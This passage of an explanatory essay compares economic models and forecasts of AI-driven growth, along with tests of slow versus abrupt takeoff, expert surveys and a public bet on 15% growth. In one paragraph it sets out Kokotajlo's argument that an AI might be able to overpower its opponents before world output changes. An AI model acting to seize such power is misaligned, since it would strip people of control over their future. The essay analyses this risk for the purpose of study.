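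Extra computation when running an AI can also make up for too little training. By default, each hundredfold increase in running compute has the same effect as a tenfold increase in training, up to a limit of 100,000 times the normal running compute. At that limit, an AI can do tasks that would normally need about 300 times as much training. If adjusted training compute grows tenfold a year, these tasks become possible two and a half years sooner. The extra running compute they need then falls a hundredfold each year, so none is needed after two and a half years. In this model, AI is therefore expensive only briefly, as long as training keeps growing that fast.

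### GATE's results and the case for them

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that world output in the default simulation can grow by more than 20% a year, doubling in under four years, once AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year, which doubles output in under three years, requires automating about 50 to 70% of tasks.

Other runs of the model add three frictions: the planner undervalues research, is unsure whether AI will ever do more than 30% of tasks, and can't move displaced workers to other jobs. With all three, world output grows 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, a rate that doubles output in about six years. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

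Other default results are implausible. World output grows by 23% in 2027 in the simulation, whereas the OECD expects 3.3%. At those rates, output would double in 3.3 years and 21 years respectively. The simulation's optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, which is nearly a quarter of world output and more than thirty times what the largest cloud companies were on course to spend on all capital projects in 2026. Accounting for undervalued research and uncertainty about automation lowers the optimal investment only to about 15% of world output.

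Potlogea and Ho call the 2027 figure extremely unlikely and say they built the model for qualitative insights, not precise predictions. They argue that huge investment could make sense because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, much of which AI could capture. Real investors may spend less because they can't capture all the benefits of research, expect taxes and regulation, or doubt that robots will work. They also allow that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. They say it omits AI's effect on general technological progress, which would make growth faster, and slow adoption and robotics, which could make it slower.

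This is a reasonable defence of the claim that large growth effects don't need full automation. But if real investors spend far less than the planner, automation will be slower, and growth will also be slower at any given share of tasks automated. At the model's default elasticity of about 0.6, free AI that did 30% of tasks would eventually raise output about 2.5-fold, even if ordinary capital kept pace. Reaching that level in five years takes growth of 20% a year, but reaching it in fifteen takes only 6%, which doubles output in about 12 years.

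The run with frictions is more informative, though it still assumes that firms use AI as soon as the planner supplies the compute. "Automated" also means only that AI can do a task. In the substantial scenario of the Anthropic Institute model, AI can affect 30% of American work, but people use it for only two fifths of that work, and growth is 5.4%.

### Comparing the models

The table converts continuous growth rates into growth over a full year. It omits Davidson's model, which is mainly about how long automation takes.

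| Economy | Model | Main assumptions | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2030 | Korinek and colleagues, modest | AI does 4% of work | 2.4% | 29 years |
| United States, 2030 | Korinek and colleagues, substantial | AI does 12% of work | 5.5% | 13 years |
| United States, 2030 | Korinek and colleagues, extreme | AI does 30% of work; capital grows quickly | 17% | 4.5 years |
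| World | GATE with frictions | AI can do 40% of tasks; displaced workers cannot change jobs | 12% | 6.1 years |
| World | GATE, default | AI can do 30% of tasks; very high investment | over 20% | under 3.8 years |
| World | GATE, default | AI can do 50–70% of tasks; very high investment | over 30% | under 2.6 years |
| Stylised | Korinek and Suh, business as usual | Tasks left to people shrink by 1% a year | 2% | 35 years |
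| Stylised | Korinek and Suh, full automation | Machines can do everything; people save 56% of output | 20% | 3.9 years |

The elasticity between tasks explains little of this spread, since it is 0.5 in two of the models and about 0.6 in the third. How much work AI takes over, and how fast, matters far more. Between the modest and extreme American scenarios, AI's share of work rises from 4% to 30% and the gain in output rises twentyfold.

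Investment is the other large source of disagreement. With the extreme scenario's other assumptions unchanged, the gain in American output ranges from 21% to 43% depending on the supply of capital. In Korinek and Suh's model, output can double in four years or in 28, depending on the saving rate. Feedback from research could matter even more over longer periods, but neither GATE nor the Anthropic Institute model allows AI research to speed up general technological progress by much.

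Running cost accounts for little of the spread in growth rates because the main versions of these models limit its effect. AI in the American scenarios is cheaper than people from the start, Korinek and Suh's machines cost the same for easy and hard tasks, and GATE's most expensive tasks become affordable within a few years. None of the growth rates in the table is for an economy in which AI can do most work but remains, for a decade, too expensive to use.

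## Forecasts, bets and the order of the doublings

The simulations leave open whether fast growth would arrive gradually or almost at once. In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test, under which a transition is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) quotes the test and its more general form, in which an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year doubling, and so on.

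Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, so even a "slow" transition means growth about six times as fast as today's. A transition counts as slow if output doubles within four years but never within one. Hanson's machine economy, which doubles every 18 months, would therefore count as slow.

### Why expensive AI could produce either order

Christiano argued that developers can usually build a worse version of a technology before a good one, and that a somewhat worse version of very powerful AI would have almost as large an effect. AI that raises growth to 50% a year, enough to double output in 1.7 years, would then arrive years before AI that raises it to 100%. High running costs support this argument because firms use expensive AI for only a few jobs at first, much as they would use weaker AI.

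However, costs may fall too quickly for this stage to last. Suppose people produce 100 units of output, growing by 3% a year, and AI workers produce 3 more. AI workers can do any job, so their output adds to people's. In the first path, each AI worker always needs the same amount of compute, and AI output grows 2.5-fold a year, as the supply of chips does. In the second, better algorithms also cut the compute each worker needs to a third each year, so AI output grows 7.5-fold a year.

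| Year | World output, same compute per AI worker | World output, compute per AI worker falls threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 103 | 103 |
| 1 | 111 | 126 |
| 2 | 125 | 275 |
| 3 | 156 | 1,375 |
| 4 | 230 | |
| 5 | 409 | |
| 6 | 852 | |

In the first path, output more than doubles in the first four years, and the first one-year doubling starts about eight months after that. In the second, output more than doubles between years 1 and 2, although in year 1 it was 37% higher than four years earlier. The order switches when AI output grows about 3.2-fold a year.

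The revenue of leading AI developers has been growing faster than that, which seems to favour the abrupt order. But the example leaves out robots, materials and tasks that only people can do, all of which make a one-year doubling less likely. Current AI also makes people more productive, so it can raise output well before it could replace them. Christiano gave the abrupt order a 30% chance in 2018 and later raised this to 40 to 50%, mostly for cases close to the boundary.

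Slow adoption can also make either order more likely. If hospitals, builders and banks adopt AI at different times, its effects are spread out. But they may all wait for the same advance, such as AI that needs no human checking. Suppose this wait keeps AI output at 3 until year 4 of the first path, and firms then use all the available AI within a year. Output rises from 116 to 409 in that year, without having doubled in the previous four years. This is an extreme case, since investors would probably not keep building chips for four years with so little to sell.

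### What history shows about the order

AI Impacts looked for times when world output had doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found only two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BCE, though it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, probably without having previously doubled in as little as 24,000 years, though records from that time are sparse. The three centuries after 1300 were nearly a third case, but an earlier doubling had finished by 1200.

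The Industrial Revolution therefore passes Christiano's test, but the period when farming began probably does not. This record only weakly supports expecting a gradual transition, because there have been few changes on that scale and the early figures are unreliable.

### Could AI become decisive before output grows?

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo, corresponding author on the historical check, argues against using output to judge AI progress. He cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. AI's abilities would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two might require different abilities and take different amounts of time to follow. An AI might be able to overpower its opponents before firms had adopted it widely enough to change world output.

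Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not pick up strongly until around 1850. Christiano was not persuaded that AI would follow this pattern. He expected AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so firms could use them for months or years before much better versions appeared. A reader suggested watching AI companies' share prices, which might rise before output does because investors try to anticipate profits.

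High running costs strengthen Kokotajlo's argument. A government might pay 100 times what a human would cost for a few military or intelligence tasks, long before a shop or hospital would pay that much for ordinary work. World output is a good measure of how much AI has enriched people on average, but it gives poor warning of what the most expensive systems can do.

### What economists and forecasters expect

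*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters (forecasters with strong records) and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and its questions were about the United States.

Respondents assigned probabilities to three scenarios for AI's abilities in 2030. On average, economists gave slow progress 39%, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, research that once took years takes months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

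An ability counted only if AI could match people's present cost and reliability. The 14% therefore leaves out human-level AI that costs more than people do now. Someone who expected AI to do every job by 2030, but at ten times the human cost, should have chosen a slower scenario.

The table shows each group's median forecast of average American growth in 2045–2049, with doubling times in brackets.

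| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% (28 years) | 3.5% (20 years) |
| AI experts | 3.0% (23 years) | 5.3% (13 years) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% (28 years) | 4.0% (18 years) |
| General public | 2.8% (25 years) | 4.5% (16 years) |

Economists were much less certain about the rapid scenario. Their median range for growth, meant to have an 80% chance of containing the true figure, ran from 1% to 7%, which implies a doubling time between 10 and 70 years. For 2025–2029, they expected growth of 3.3% with rapid progress, a rate that would double output in 21 years. This forecast is unsurprisingly low, because most of that period comes before the scenario's AI would exist.

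The forecast for 2045–2049 is harder to explain. It implies that if AI could do most work at human cost by 2030, the economy in 2050 would be only 25% larger than in the economists' overall forecast. AI that merely matches human cost adds little, but its cost could fall over the next two decades. The economists cited slow adoption, ageing, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. These could keep growth low for some years, but they would have to remain very strong for two decades to hold it at 3.5%.

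The sample also calls for some caution, because only 147 of the 4,866 experts the institute contacted completed the survey. Only two of the 69 economists in the sample came from the institute's group of well-known economists. Karger and colleagues say that showing respondents past growth rates may have pulled their forecasts towards those rates. In February 2026, a separate panel thought rapid progress more likely but made similar economic forecasts. Both groups responded before the advances in AI later that year.

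In an earlier tournament, in 2022, the institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts to estimate the chance that the world economy would grow more than 15% in some year before 2100, a pace that doubles output in five years. According to Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the median superforecaster moved from 5% to 2.5% after reading the other side's arguments, while the median AI expert stayed at 25%. In a follow-up, 22 people with opposing views each spent 20 to 80 hours studying one another's arguments, but their forecasts did not converge.

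Asterisk concludes that the arguments on both sides are too weak to overcome people's starting beliefs. This seems right for many growth models, because their results depend on assumptions that nobody can yet check.

### Predictions from AI companies

People at AI companies often predict much faster growth. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15% a year, which would double output in five to seven years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that growth could reach 30% or more, which would double output in 2.6 years or less. Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100% a year, but two doublings over the decade would require growth of only 15% a year.

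In October 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told a meeting of the IMF and World Bank in Bangkok that American output could reach $44 trillion by 2030. The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026) reports that he called this "very outlandish" but said continued improvement in AI implied it. The increase from $30 trillion to $44 trillion would be 47%, though the article describes it as nearly doubling the economy.

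The figure comes from the extreme scenario in Korinek and colleagues' model for Anthropic, to which they gave no probability. 新智元's *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (2026) explains that the model economy would produce $33.5 trillion in 2030, at 2025 prices, without further effects from AI. Output would be $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario, $36.3 trillion in the substantial one and $44.4 trillion, or 32.4% more than the baseline, in the extreme one. In an earlier interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*, Clark predicted growth of 3 to 5% a year, which would double output in 14 to 23 years. He may have changed his mind, but the two figures do not conflict if he expects 3 to 5% growth and the other figure is an extreme case.

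Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, has given a lower estimate. Based on how people use current models, he thinks AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American productivity growth as its use spreads, according to 赵 (2026), in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来*. If output would otherwise grow 2% a year, this would make it double in about 19 years instead of 35. His estimate assumes no further improvement in AI, so it does not contradict Amodei's prediction about more capable systems.

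### The 2033 bet

In August 2026, five people bet on whether American output per person would rise by at least 15% over any one-year period before 2034, a rate that would double it in five years. The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* uses an official series of quarterly GDP per person, adjusted for inflation. The fast-growth side wins if the figure for any quarter through the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest figure recorded up to a year earlier. A rebound from a recession therefore doesn't count unless output also rises well above its earlier peak. If official statistics ever count AI systems as part of the population, GDP will still be divided by the number of humans for the bet.

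The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. Benjamin Moll staked $40,000 against it, and Andrew Ho staked $200,000 against it. The bet settles as soon as a quarter qualifies in the data. If none does, it settles when the first estimate for the end of 2033 appears, probably in early 2034. If a quarter's growth comes out between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the third official estimate for that quarter. All payments rise with consumer prices.

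The stakes total $60,000 against $240,000, odds of four to one. At these odds, betting on fast growth makes money on average only if its chance is above 20%. This 20% is a break-even point, not anyone's stated forecast. Money would probably matter less to the winners in a booming economy, so people betting on fast growth for personal gain might want better odds. This applies less to MacAskill, whose winnings would go to charity.

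EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), published in November, reports different stakes and names, with Moll risking $80,000 to win $20,000, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the fast-growth side and Robin Hanson on the other. The article relies on a summary by the economist Arnold Kling, so it may describe later additions to the bet or contain errors.

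A temporary surge in growth could be enough to win the bet. In the extreme American scenario, total output grows at 15.4% a year around 2030. Output per person grows slightly more slowly, but just fast enough to win if that pace lasts a full year. Growth in the substantial scenario would fall far short. But we would learn little from the result about the order of the doublings, since four years of 15% growth multiply output by only 1.75.

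### Capability, cost and the question asked

Tom Cunningham collected growth forecasts from economists and people in the AI industry, and concluded that they disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, not about economics. Karger and colleagues found nearly the opposite among the economists they surveyed. About 84% of the spread in those economists' growth forecasts for 2030 came from each person's own uncertainty. Disagreement about how much growth a given level of AI would bring accounted for 16%, and disagreement about how likely each level was accounted for 0.3%.

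The two conclusions are compatible because the importance of AI progress depends on how much growth people expect from it. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress means growth of 3.3% instead of 2.5%, moving from 6.7% to 20% raises the expected growth rate by only 0.1 percentage points. If it means growth of 30%, the same change raises it by 3.7 points. Two economists could also choose the same scenario while imagining different AI, so the 16% may include some disagreement about capability.

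Cost and adoption also account for part of the gap. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American productivity by no more than 0.71% in total over ten years. According to *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025), he assumed that AI could help with 20% of tasks, that using it would be profitable for 23% of those, and that it would cut labour costs for them by 27%. The table shows the results of changing these assumptions one after another, using the Cobb–Douglas formula and assuming 2% growth from other sources.

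| Assumptions | Gain from AI over ten years | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 0.8% | 2.1% | 34 years |
| AI is profitable for every task it can help with | 3.7% | 2.4% | 30 years |
| AI can also do every other task | 20% | 3.9% | 18 years |
| AI also costs a tenth as much as people | 270% | 16% | 4.6 years |

Making AI profitable for more tasks adds little growth if it can help with only a fifth of them. Making it capable of more tasks adds more, but most of the difference between 2% and 16% growth appears only when AI can do everything and is very cheap. If AI did only Acemoglu's original share of tasks, cutting its cost to a tenth would raise output by about 6% over the decade. The effects of disagreements about capability and cost therefore multiply, so neither accounts for a fixed share of the gap.

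Forecasts differ even on capability alone. In a November 2026 debate, Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it at more than 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Someone who shares his view could expect explosive growth this century and still bet against it happening by 2033.

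Some of the apparent disagreement arises because the forecasts answer different questions. The survey asked for average American growth over five years, the 2033 bet needs only one exceptional year, and the tournament asked about any year before 2100 for the whole world. People also disagree about whether official statistics would capture the change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports that some of the survey respondents who expected the fastest growth doubted that American GDP would remain a useful measure. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, by the economist Bryan Caplan, describes a bet that addresses this problem. It runs to the end of 2044 and depends partly on world output "conceptually, as opposed to officially", with Caplan himself as the judge.
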